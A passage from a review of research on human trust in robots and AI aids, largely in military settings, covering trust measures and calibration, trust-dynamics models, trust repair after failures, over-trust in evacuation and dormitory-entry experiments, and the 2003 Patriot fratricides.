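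After each round, the students answered four questions about their trust in the agent. They reported less trust when it was unreliable and when it gave no explanation. The researchers measured reliance as 12 minus the number of the agent's pins that a student moved. Reliance fell by about a third of a pin in each case, too little to distinguish from chance. But the students took about 14 seconds longer to move a pin when the agent was unreliable.

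The measure of reliance may be partly to blame. A student who left a bad pin for their partner to move would appear to have relied on the agent. Eloy and colleagues acknowledge that shared decisions may have made the measure less sensitive. The same problem would arise in any military crew that makes decisions together.

The team compared brain activity in the 15 seconds before a student moved a pin (a rejection) with activity in similar periods when the student left the pin alone. A region behind the middle of the forehead, which earlier research links to judging other people, was more active before rejections, but only when the agent explained itself or was reliable. When the agent was unreliable, a region further forward was less active before rejections. Any monitor built on these signals would therefore need data on the machine's behavior to interpret the person's brain activity.

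Eloy and colleagues concluded that predicting trust from the 15 seconds before a decision is feasible. They had taken only a first step towards this, because they had compared group averages and not yet trained a model to predict individual decisions. They also made at least 24 comparisons, across four brain regions, two blood signals and at least three conditions. Three comparisons passed the usual statistical threshold, when about one would be expected to pass by chance. The students sat at desks, and pilot tests had suggested that they could comfortably do the task in the cap for at most two hours.

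### Why a trust score cannot show miscalibration

Suppose a soldier's ratings of a mine detector average 5 out of 7 on the Jian trust scale. This could be over-trust if the detector finds 60% of the mines and under-trust if it finds 95%. No rule converts a 5 into a percentage, so even an evaluator who knows the detector's record cannot compare the soldier's score with it.

Behaviour allows a better test when the evaluator knows which advice was right. Suppose a robot advises two soldiers on whether each of 100 stretches of road is safe, and its advice is right for 80 and wrong for 20. Soldier A accepts 76 of the right pieces of advice and 14 of the wrong ones. Soldier B accepts 56 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones. Since each stretch is either safe or not, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer. A therefore makes 82 correct decisions (76 acceptances and 6 rejections)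 and B makes 74 (56 acceptances and 18 rejections).

B is much better than A at telling good advice from bad. B accepts 70% of the right advice and 10% of the wrong, a gap of 60 percentage points, while A accepts 95% and 70%, a gap of 25. A looks better on the previous measure, and A's overall acceptance rate of 90% also seems better matched to the robot's 80% accuracy than B's 58%.

Now suppose that accepting wrong advice costs ten times as much as rejecting right advice, because a vehicle may hit a mine where it would otherwise have lost some time. A's errors cost 144 (4 + 14 × 10) and B's cost 44 (24 + 2 × 10). Three simple policies help to put these results in context:

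| Who decides | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier A | 76 | 14 | 82 | 144 |
| Soldier B | 56 | 2 | 74 | 44 |
| Accept everything | 80 | 20 | 80 | 200 |
| Accept 80 at random | 64 | 16 | 68 | 176 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

Someone who accepts 80 pieces of advice at random has an acceptance rate that exactly matches the robot's 80% accuracy, but makes fewer correct decisions than either soldier. A makes the most correct decisions but would do less harm by ignoring the robot. The ranking doesn't depend on the factor of ten, because B's errors do less harm than A's whenever accepting wrong advice is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as rejecting right advice.

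B's 24 rejections of good advice may reflect caution rather than under-trust. Given the harm assigned to each kind of mistake, a soldier should accept advice only if it is more than 10/11, or about 91%, likely to be right. A soldier who correctly judges some advice to be 85% likely to be right should still reject it. To distinguish caution from under-trust, an evaluator has to ask the soldier how likely the advice is to be right and compare the answers with the results.

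Calibration error is the difference between a person's trust and a machine's capability, with both measured on the same scale. Evaluators should calculate it separately for each condition so that opposite errors do not cancel out, as they did for the soldier with the flat 77.5% estimate.

### A simulation in which the worst robot had the most trust

*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, from March 2026, shows how much depends on the choice of scale and starting point. It describes a computer model in which five simulated people and five simulated robots work together for about 33 simulated hours. Each person's trust is a number from 0 to 100. The program ran each scenario 50 times.

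| Scenario | Robot reliability | Starting trust | Average trust reported | Tasks completed successfully | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | 50.8% | 11.5 |
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | 63.8% | 52.1 |
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | 33.4% | 33.2 |

When the model varied reliability and held other settings constant, more reliable robots earned more trust (r = 0.59). The unreliable robot had the most trust of any scenario, but the simulated people began with trust of 70 in that robot and only 20 in the most reliable one. Trust in the unreliable robot was about 3 points above its starting value, compared with 18 points for the reliable one. The paper nevertheless warns that sustained work with unreliable machines can inflate trust.

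It is still odd that trust rose when the robot failed more often than it succeeded, since the model gave each failure more weight than each success. Other rules, such as those that let trust grow through communication, presumably account for the increase. Because the result depends on the simulation's assumptions, it does not show that real soldiers would trust a failing robot more.

The calibration errors also depend on what trust is compared with. They are close to the difference between trust and the robot's set reliability, and by that standard the baseline team under-trusts its robots by about 11 points. Compared with the share of tasks completed successfully, the same team over-trusts them by about 8 points. Neither comparison is clearly right, because a trust level of 58.6 in the model does not necessarily mean that someone expects success 58.6% of the time.

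The model also reproduced only four of the eight target correlations from the updated Hancock meta-analysis. It may help generate ideas to test with people, but its numbers are not reliable enough to predict how much soldiers will trust a particular robot.

### Measuring soldiers' trust in AI weapons

Surveys of military personnel are often about machines the respondents have never used. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes a survey at two US war colleges in October 2023. Respondents read about an imagined war fought with a new AI technology and rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5. *Trust but Verify* notes that the respondents do not represent the US military. They also had nothing at stake, so their answers are closer to opinions about a policy than to trust as this field defines it.

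A US Army laboratory has tried to measure soldiers' trust in autonomous weapons under conditions closer to battle. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) thought that general questionnaires missed what is distinctive about trusting a weapon in battle. They collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, including a table-top war game, a virtual environment, mock battles and live firing. The weapons were mainly armed drones and four-legged robots carrying guns.

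With advice from experienced soldiers at West Point, the team wrote questions that let respondents choose between an AI and a "battle buddy", a fellow soldier. They covered actions that could cost lives, such as staying concealed, providing covering fire, protecting a flank, avoiding fire on friendly troops and carrying out orders to kill. This comparison strengthens the questionnaire because a commander usually has to choose between sending the machine and sending a person.

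In the first results, factor analysis of answers from three of the events sorted the questions into four groups. One group covered whether the device followed the mission plan and worked properly, another whether it was negligent or dangerous, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained favourable questions about trust, but they ran in the opposite direction from what the team expected. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, and suspected that some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

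Practical problems also made trust harder to measure. In one live-fire exercise, three groups of soldiers were to use a drone that performed with varying success, which could have shown whether their trust followed its performance. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers trained on it aligned its sights and completed a practice round. The war game's discussions were held in a classified room, so the team had to screen the transcripts for sensitive information.

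The laboratory also asked 22 soldiers what level of confidence, as a percentage, an AI would have to report before they would take action (Mezzacappa, 2025, in *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*). They answered separately for a human target, a four-legged robot and a vehicle, and for different stages of an attack. Another ten answered similar questions under stricter and looser rules for opening fire. These thresholds resemble the 91% in the road example. They show how much certainty soldiers want, but an evaluator would still have to check whether an AI that reports 91% confidence is right 91% of the time.

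Even with reliable equipment and a good questionnaire, the test used for soldiers A and B is hard to repeat in war. If a soldier rejects a robot's route, nobody may ever learn whether it was safe, so the evaluator cannot tell good rejections from bad ones. Errors may also be rare. If a robot gives wrong advice once in a hundred times, a soldier would need about 2,000 pieces of advice to see 20 errors, the number in the example. Trainers can bury dummy mines and arrange for more errors, but soldiers will know the mines cannot hurt them.

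## How does trust change after success and failure?

Researchers who ask people repeatedly how much they trust a robot usually find that trust rises slowly while the robot succeeds and drops sharply when it fails. A single questionnaire at the end of an exercise can't show these changes, because a soldier whose trust has fallen to 5 out of 7 gives the same answer as one whose trust has risen to 5. Almost all of the evidence for this pattern comes from students and online volunteers who played games, watched videos or solved puzzles. One of the experiments below included Dutch military personnel, but they too only watched videos.

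### Why a failure can outweigh several successes

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve puzzles with a real one-armed robot. After a first puzzle in which the robot made no mistakes, participants' trust averaged 6.66 out of 7. In the second puzzle the robot froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. Average trust fell to 5.69, although none of these mistakes could hurt anyone.

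Some of this asymmetry is reasonable. Suppose someone expects a robot to succeed 90% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it succeed nine times and fail once. Another success raises their estimate to about 91% (10 out of 11), while a failure lowers it to about 82% (9 out of 11). The failure has a much larger effect because it was more surprising. This person gives every result equal weight, so their estimate will still approach the robot's true success rate in the long run. Lasting under-trust requires an additional cause, such as habitually counting each failure more than once.

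### The Beta model

In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) built a model that allows for this extra weight. It represents a person's trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). The curve's shape depends on alpha, which stands for good experience with the robot, and beta, which stands for bad experience. Expected trust is alpha/(alpha + beta).

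Alpha and beta start at values that represent what the person believes before seeing the robot work. Each success adds a fixed amount to alpha, and each failure adds a fixed amount to beta. In the following invented example, a success adds 1 and a failure adds 3.

| Event | Alpha | Beta | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Four successes | 10 | 4 | 0.71 |
| One failure | 10 | 7 | 0.59 |

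The single failure lowers trust slightly more than the four successes raised it. Its effect also depends on when it happens. If it had come first, it would have lowered trust from 0.60 to 0.46. After 80 successes and 20 failures, alpha is 86 and beta is 64, and one more failure lowers trust by only about 0.01.

If the robot's success rate is r, and successes and failures have weights s and f, trust settles at rs/(rs + (1 − r)f). With s = 1 and f = 3, trust in a robot that succeeds 80% of the time settles at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.57. More experience will not correct this underestimate, because every further hundred tasks add about 80 to alpha and 60 to beta. With the same weights, trust in the mine detector would settle at 0.86 on dry roads, where it finds 95% of the mines, and at 0.33 on wet ones, where it finds 60%. The soldier would trust it too little in both conditions and overestimate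 the difference between them.

These figures count as under-trust only if trust of 0.57 means the person expects the robot to succeed 57% of the time, and is not just being cautious about serious failures.

### How well the model predicts people

Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from 39 people, whose average age was 24. In a simulation, the participants steered four drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. They had help from an automatic detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They reported their trust after each of 100 trials.

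To predict one person's trust, the model learned typical starting values and weights from the other 38 people. It then adjusted them to fit the person's first ten trust reports and one further report every ten trials. Its average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. When the model received a new report only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085.

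The comparison may make the new model look better than it is. The two older models can also use other information, such as how often the operator steps in, but Guo and Yang removed this information so that all three would work from the robot's performance. They also did not test the simplest alternative, assuming that trust stays where the person last reported it.

For most participants, failures lowered trust more than successes raised it, as in the example. But the model fitted some people badly. Guo and Yang called one group "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down, and another "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did.

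The model also assumes that the robot's ability never changes and that the person learns the result of each task immediately. If a software update raised the robot's success rate from 80% to 95% after the first hundred tasks in the example, trust after another hundred tasks would be only about 0.70, well below the 0.86 at which it would eventually settle. A soldier who knew about the update might reasonably give the old record less weight, but the model has no rule for doing so.

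### A model based on memory

*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) treats trust as a product of ordinary memory. Its model uses ACT-R, a general computer simulation of how people remember and decide. Each memory records a situation, a choice and its outcome. Memories become stronger with repetition and weaker with time. In the formula for a memory's strength, each use counts for one divided by the square root of its age, so a use four minutes ago counts half as much as a use one minute ago.

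When a new choice comes up, the memory model predicts the outcome from a weighted average of past outcomes. Strong memories and memories of similar situations have the most weight, so the model can predict that a detector will do well on dry roads and badly on wet ones. The basic Beta model keeps a single running total, so it needs a separate count for each condition to do the same. More recent events also usually count for more in the memory model, while the order of events makes no difference in the Beta model. For example, the Beta model leaves trust at 0.59 whether a failure comes before or after four successes.

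The team compared the model with 16 people who searched aerial images for a target. For each image, they could ask either an automated assistant or a human commander which way to go. The assistant answered at once but was right only 70% of the time, while the commander was always right but took five seconds. Before choosing, they saw how old the assistant's data was, how many sensors had detected the target, or both. Afterwards they estimated how often the assistant was right.

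| Information shown | People's average estimate | Model's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the data | 75% | 77% |
| Number of sensors | 74% | 80% |
| Both, as text | 82% | 80% |
| Both, as a picture | 80% | 81% |

People's estimates were 4 to 12 points too high, the opposite of the lasting under-trust in the Beta example. One likely reason is that they could choose the commander when the data looked poor, so they did not see some of the assistant's failures. When the model was given both kinds of information, the assistant was right in about 82% of the cases where the model chose it. An estimate of 80% may therefore have been accurate for the cases where people chose the assistant but too high across all cases. A soldier who sends a robot out only in good weather could overestimate its reliability in the same way.

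The model came within 1 to 6 points of the people's averages, but Lebiere and colleagues had used the same people's data to develop it, so this does not show that it can predict others. Guo and Yang's test was harder because they predicted each person's trust from trial to trial. But Lebiere and colleagues measured estimates of reliability rather than trust, so the results do not show which model is better.

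The memory model also predicts that early failures do more damage, though this was tested only in simulations, without human participants. When the simulated operator saw only the age of the data, it chose the commander 49% of the time if extra failures came in the first third of the trials, and 40% if the same number was spread throughout. Putting them in the middle third had much the same effect as spreading them out. The damage appeared only in the model's choices. The paper says that the model's final estimates of reliability fell, but its table shows them slightly higher than in the simulations without extra failures.

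*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fitted a different model to data from 16 online participants and estimated a 94% probability that a participant began with low trust. The paper suggests that this was partly due to failures during the practice trials.

People can come to trust a machine that keeps making mistakes. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite two examples. In a study by Alzahrani and colleagues, trust in a small humanoid robot rose over several sessions although the robot's error rate stayed the same. In another by Kahr and colleagues, logistics workers came to trust an imperfect planning system as they learned to anticipate and adjust its suggestions. People in both studies may have learned when to expect errors, which makes a machine more useful even if it does not improve.

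### From one robot to its replacement

Soldiers who lose a robot in battle may receive another of the same model or a different one. Their experience with the first robot will probably affect how they treat the second. In *Multi-device trust transfer* (Okuoka, Enami and colleagues, 2022), 600 people in Japan watched a computer-generated video of a self-driving car parking successfully. Before and after the video, they rated their trust in a second machine, either a self-driving truck or a delivery drone.

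Trust in the second machine rose after the video, by about as much for the drone as for the truck. General trust rose less among participants who were shown a separate on-screen character for each machine, with its own name and voice, than among those who saw one character move from the first machine to the second. Giving each machine its own identity might therefore discourage people from treating experience with one as evidence about another.

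The evidence that trust transfers from one machine to another has gaps. Every group watched a successful video, so some of the rise in trust could have come from answering the questions twice or becoming familiar with the task. The team also did not check whether participants understood that they were rating a different machine. The instructions included examples of failure, but the team did not test how the first machine's failure at its task affects trust in the second. Commanders therefore cannot use the study to predict whether a bad experience with one robot will reduce trust in its replacement.

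When people carry trust over from one robot to its replacement, how firmly they hold it may matter as much as how high it is. After 100 tasks in the Beta example, alpha is 86 and beta is 64. If a soldier transfers all of this experience to the replacement, the new robot's first failure lowers trust from 0.57 to 0.56. If the soldier transfers only a tenth of it, trust still starts at 0.57, but the first failure lowers it to 0.48. The firmer trust makes sense if the two robots are identical, but is dangerous if the replacement looks the same and has a different detector.

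People can also learn how much to trust a robot from their teammates. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to teams by combining a teammate's trust in the robot with a person's direct experience of it. It assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully and can express it as a single number. A single number leaves out details that a departing crew could tell its successors, such as that the robot drives well but gets lost in smoke.

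### Apologies, explanations and promises

Trust repair is what a robot or its operators do to restore trust after a failure. *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 66 people, mostly students, played a shooting game with a robot adviser. Participants believed the robot was autonomous, but a hidden person controlled it (a Wizard of Oz study). The robot first gave correct advice to take shelter. It then told the player to move forward, and an enemy appeared. Afterwards it admitted its mistake to every player. Depending on the group, it also said it was really sorry, explained the mistake (the enemy was carrying an ally's weapon), did both or did neither.

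Trust recovered clearly only when the robot gave both the explanation and the expression of regret. With regret alone, the recovery fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). But trust in the group that heard both had fallen furthest before the apology, so it had more room to recover, and it still ended lower than in the group that heard neither. The messages did not reliably change players' willingness to follow the robot's next advice. Average willingness to take shelter was 5.85 when the robot first advised it and 4.43 after the failure.

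*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) compared 64 civilians with 65 participants recruited through the Dutch Ministry of Defence. Participants watched videos of a house search in which a drone failed to warn of a thief or a smoking bomb. Half then received an apology in which the drone blamed a faulty sensor signal or faulty object detection and said it was sorry for putting them in danger. On a six-point scale, civilians' trust recovered by 0.80 points with the apology and 0.34 without it. In the military group, the apology made no reliable difference.

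Some military participants later said that soldiers often admit being wrong but rarely say "I am sorry". This may explain the result, but the two groups also differed in age and sex. The researchers also analysed them as separate studies and did not test whether the apology's effect differed between them. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that what works on students will work on soldiers.

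A robot can also lose trust by refusing a request. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game in which a robot declined, halfway through, to help with a fire. Half of the players read only "I'm busy", while the others read that the robot first had to help someone evacuate the building. The robot became available again after 30 seconds. Trust fell by similar amounts in both groups at first, but by the end it had recovered much further among those given the explanation.

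| Experiment and group | Scale maximum | Before | Just after | Later | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting game, all groups | 7 | 5.06 | 4.01 | 4.44 | 41% |
| House search, civilians | 6 | 4.45 | 2.73 | 3.29 | 33% |
| House search, military | 6 | 4.19 | 2.71 | 3.43 | 49% |
| Firefighting, "I'm busy" | 10 | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 | 51% |
| Firefighting, explanation | 10 | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 | 98% |

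The last row shows the strongest recovery, but trust fell over the game when measured with a longer questionnaire, Schaefer's 0-to-100 scale. It fell by 5.8 points among players who had received the explanation and by 6.4 points among the others.

In the puzzle experiment, Tabatabaei and colleagues also varied whether the robot acknowledged its mistakes. When it misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, participants trusted it more if it admitted that something might have gone wrong than if it carried on as though nothing had happened. Naming the mistake, apologising and correcting it did not reliably increase trust beyond the level achieved by the vague admission. In *REX* (2024), an online study, participants preferred a robot that tried to fix its failure over one that did nothing, and found even a partial repair helpful.

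Promises are a riskier way for a robot to repair trust after a failure. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one experiment in which a promise to do better restored more trust than an explanation did, and another in which the robot failed again after making a promise and trust fell further than if it had said nothing.

Repeated failures limit how much a robot can repair trust by what it says. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023) describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes. None of the responses tested (apologies, denials, explanations and promises) fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that neither its perceived ability nor its perceived integrity fully recovered. In a separate comparison, people rated a robot's integrity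 lower after apologies, denials and promises when it looked human than when it looked like a machine.

The Beta example suggests why recovery takes so long. Three failures at the start lower trust from 0.60 to 0.32, and it takes 14 successes in a row to bring it back. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time has about a 4% chance of succeeding 14 times in a row.

### When repair makes trust more accurate

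In these experiments, trust repair mostly counts as successful if trust returns to its earlier level, but that level may have been wrong. Suppose an apology raises trust from 0.59 to 0.71, reversing the drop caused by the failure in the Beta example. If the robot succeeds 80% of the time, the apology narrows the gap between trust and the robot's success rate from 21 percentage points to 9. If the robot succeeds only half the time, the apology widens that gap from 9 points to 21. A person who does not fully regain trust after three mistakes in a short task may be judging the robot correctly.

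An explanation can contain a great deal of information about how well the robot will do next time, while an expression of regret contains almost none. But an explanation does not always justify more trust. The drone in the house search blamed a faulty signal from its infrared camera in one of the buildings, and did not say that anyone had fixed the fault. Taken literally, this was a reason to doubt its next advice, yet the apology raised civilians' trust. In the shooting game, the explanation gave players a reason to be careful when an enemy might be carrying an ally's weapon. The questionnaire was about the robot in general, so it could not show whether they had learned this.

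The firefighting robot's explanation could make trust more accurate because it was true. The robot was helping someone out of the building, and a player who read only "I'm busy" might have mistaken a sensible decision for a fault. But the players could not see the person being rescued, so a false excuse might have had the same effect on their trust. For a robot's messages to improve calibration, someone has to check them against what the robot did.

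When a robot fails, the most useful response for a military unit may be to repair it and then test it. If a technician replaces a faulty camera, the robot deserves more trust, and a few trial runs give soldiers evidence of the improvement. A promise to do better is justified only after a change like this. Otherwise, the accurate response is to leave trust low or lower it further.

De Visser and colleagues drew on research into how couples maintain their relationships to develop a theory of how people and robots calibrate trust over long periods. The theory includes trust repair for when trust is too low and "trust dampening" for when it is too high. To dampen trust, a robot might warn that a task is likely to exceed its abilities. Calibration is therefore a continuing task, even in weeks when nothing goes wrong, because trust may rise too far during them.

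### Aiming for sufficient trust

In 2026, Webb and Hunt proposed that teams aim for good-enough, or "satisficing", trust instead of focusing on repairing it. Their system would estimate trust during a mission from behaviour, such as how often people hand tasks to the robot or override it, and compare the estimate with what the next task requires. If trust was too low, the robot could explain itself or a person could take more control. If the robot was becoming a poor match for the task, the system would lower trust.

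The proposal suits emergencies, when there may be no time or need to restore trust fully. Trust can be sufficient even when it is somewhat miscalibrated, as long as the error does not change the decision. Suppose a unit should send a robot whenever it has more than an even chance of success. A soldier whose trust has settled at 0.57 will make the right decision about a robot that succeeds 80% of the time, despite underestimating it by 23 points. If the next task requires a 70% chance, the same soldier will wrongly leave the robot behind.

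The evidence so far covers only parts of the proposal. Webb and Hunt describe an experiment in which 22 people each searched a test area of about 200 square metres with two wheeled robots. At one point the researchers deliberately interrupted communications. One participant said, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." Changes in trust were correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most, so movement might give early warning that trust is falling. A correlation among 22 people can't show that a system could measure one person's trust this way, and Webb and Hunt accept that such measures need more evidence.

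The firefighting game comes closest to testing whether trust is sufficient, because Webb and colleagues tracked trust through a mission and after the robot refused a request. However, they did not define a sufficient level. Players who read only "I'm busy" finished with trust at 6.21 out of 10. That may have been enough for them to keep working with the robot, but the game could not test this because everyone had to use the robot for some of the fires. A proper test would let players refuse the robot's help, establish in advance how much trust each task needs, and compare the results of teams that manage trust with those of teams that do not.

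## When do people trust robots too much?

People sometimes keep relying on a machine that has just failed in front of them, even though a single failure lowered trust in most trust-repair experiments. They also sometimes rely on a machine they know nothing about. Such cases are hard to interpret, because people may follow a robot out of politeness, curiosity or obedience rather than trust. Most of the experimental evidence comes from students and online volunteers. The best-documented military case concerns a missile system whose crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

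### Following a robot through smoke

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire to find out whether people would follow a robot that had already led them badly. The 42 volunteers, mostly college students, did not know the experiment's purpose. The researchers asked them to follow a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which a hidden researcher controlled. In the main study, the robot led half of the 26 participants to a conference room without trouble and the other half by an obviously roundabout route.

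While each volunteer read an article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The door they had used to enter the building was marked with exit signs. All 26 followed the robot. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the team had expected people not to follow a robot that had proved unreliable.

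The other 16 volunteers took part in smaller follow-up conditions in which the robot failed more seriously. For several, the robot stopped on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In some cases it later pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette gave R&D World totals for all 42 volunteers, which imply that 11 of these 16 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency.

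All 13 people in the main study who had seen the robot lead badly still followed it, but the groups were small, so the true rate among similar people could be as low as about 75%.

The participants may have followed the robot for several reasons. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) reports that some mentioned the robot's sign, which lit up during the emergency. A sign is little evidence of how well a robot can navigate. Outside a laboratory, however, a visitor could reasonably assume that the building's owner had tested an official emergency guide, and so would partly be trusting the owner.

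The volunteers may also have been obeying the researchers, who had asked them at the start to follow the robot and never told them to stop. Georgia Tech Research Institute suggests instead that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Some volunteers may not have believed the fire was real. Wagner, who worked on the 2016 study, accepts in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that it is difficult to stage a convincing emergency for people who know they are in an experiment. Someone who thinks the smoke is harmless risks nothing by following the robot, and trust requires vulnerability. Even those who did believe in the fire had a good reason to try the back exit, because the smoke was in the corridor they had come through. But this does not explain why anyone would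 head for a dark room full of furniture.

### Later evacuation studies

In a later virtual experiment, Wagner's laboratory tested whether people would still follow a robot if a crowd ran the other way. Remote participants first followed a robot to a meeting room, and it either made mistakes on the way or did not. When the emergency began, either one robot offered to lead them all the way to an exit, or a series of stationary robots pointed the way.

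| What participants had seen | Followed a robot that led them | Followed robots that pointed |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd | Under 12% | 3% |

When a robot led participants, an earlier mistake by the robot cut the share who followed it by a fifth, and the presence of a crowd cut it by two fifths. If these effects were independent, 36% would have followed the robot when both were present, but fewer than 12% did. Perhaps people who already doubted the robot treated the crowd as confirmation. These participants took the robot's mistakes into account far more than the volunteers in the smoke had. However, Nayyar and Wagner (2023), in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, warn that simulations may not provoke the same visceral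 response as real emergencies. Choosing the crowd over the robot also doesn't prove good judgement, since crowds can go the wrong way too.

Physical experiments have continued to find that people follow robots. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning, and 95% of the 112 participants followed a robot towards a distant, less familiar exit. In one condition of the same team's *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), a remotely driven robot led each participant to a desk. Four minutes later the alarm sounded, the robot gestured towards the door, and 12 of 14 people followed it. But this robot had worked properly and led them to a real exit, so the result shows compliance and not necessarily over-trust.

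*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated a physical experiment of this kind in virtual reality and found that participants' choices of exit closely matched those in the original. This match makes virtual reality a more credible substitute for a staged alarm. It does not show what people would do in a real fire, because participants may have doubted the danger in both versions.

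*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that deals with the problem of obedience more directly, but reports no results. Before any emergency, the robot tells participants that they may use any exit and has them lead the way out of one building. In the next building, it makes two obvious navigation errors. A fire or a shooting then begins, and the robot leads them away from clearly marked exits. Participants who still follow it have at least practised leaving without its guidance.

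### A robot at the dormitory door

People may also let a robot into places it should not enter. In March 2016, Booth and colleagues placed a small wheeled robot at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories and had it ask passers-by for help. Signs at the doors told residents not to let others follow them in. A hidden operator drove the robot and chose its replies. In some trials it carried cookies and displayed the name of a made-up delivery company, Robot Grub.

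| Who met the robot, and what it wanted | Trials in which they helped | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One person, plain robot asking to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 4% to 46% |
| A group, plain robot asking to enter | 10 of 14 (71%) | 42% to 92% |
| One person, delivery robot asking to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 53% to 92% |
| A group, delivery robot asking to enter | 8 of 10 (80%) | 44% to 97% |
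| One person, plain robot asking to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12% to 74% |

The last column gives the range of true rates that fit each result reasonably well. The ranges are wide, but people on their own were clearly more likely to let in the delivery robot than the plain one. Many of those who met the plain robot said they could not tell what it was for.

Booth and colleagues suggest that groups let the robot in more often than individuals did because people felt reassured by one another and suppressed their doubts. But groups could also have done so more often because only one member had to be willing to hold the door. If each person independently had a 19% chance of helping, a pair would let the robot in 34% of the time and a group of four 56% of the time. The groups, most of which were pairs, did so 71% of the time. This suggests that being in a group did change people's behaviour, but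 only 16 people were tested alone, so the true rate for individuals could be high enough to explain the whole difference.

The experiment also did not send a human stranger with a box of cookies to the same doors, so it cannot show whether people trusted the robot more than they would have trusted a person. The closest figure the team found is from 1999, when undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. People may simply be careless about letting anyone through a door, whether robot or human.

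Booth and colleagues counted every entry as over-trust, but some people had motives other than trust. One participant said she let the robot in only to share a video of it. In 15 of the 72 trials, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. The team suspects that these people expected someone else, such as a security guard, to deal with the danger. A person who opens the door to a robot they think may be a bomb is complying with it without fully trusting it.

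The sign on the evacuation robot and the box of cookies both gave a robot authority that it had not earned by its performance. People may also obey an armed robot without thinking its authority is legitimate. Wagner recommends that evacuation robots use lights, forceful gestures and commands to make people leave a burning building, where hesitation can kill. These features would be just as effective at making people follow a robot that was heading the wrong way. His first principle is therefore that a robot must do no harm, and he wants developers to demonstrate this before anyone deploys the robot.

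### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Like soldiers who work with ground robots, crews of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, have to decide whether to rely on software that they cannot fully check. In March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. In April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot. The shootings led to official inquiries.

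Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the shootings as a cascade of human and machine failures, which began with an error in an automated aid. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary lists several causes of the Tornado's loss:

| Factor | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Automation | The software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, because its criteria for such missiles were very broad |
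| Identification | The Tornado's system for identifying itself as friendly was probably not working |
| Training | Crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms |
| Procedure | The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence at anything the system had classified this way |
| Communications | The battery was still waiting for equipment that would have given it a fuller picture of the airspace |
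| Time pressure | The crew had about a minute to decide |

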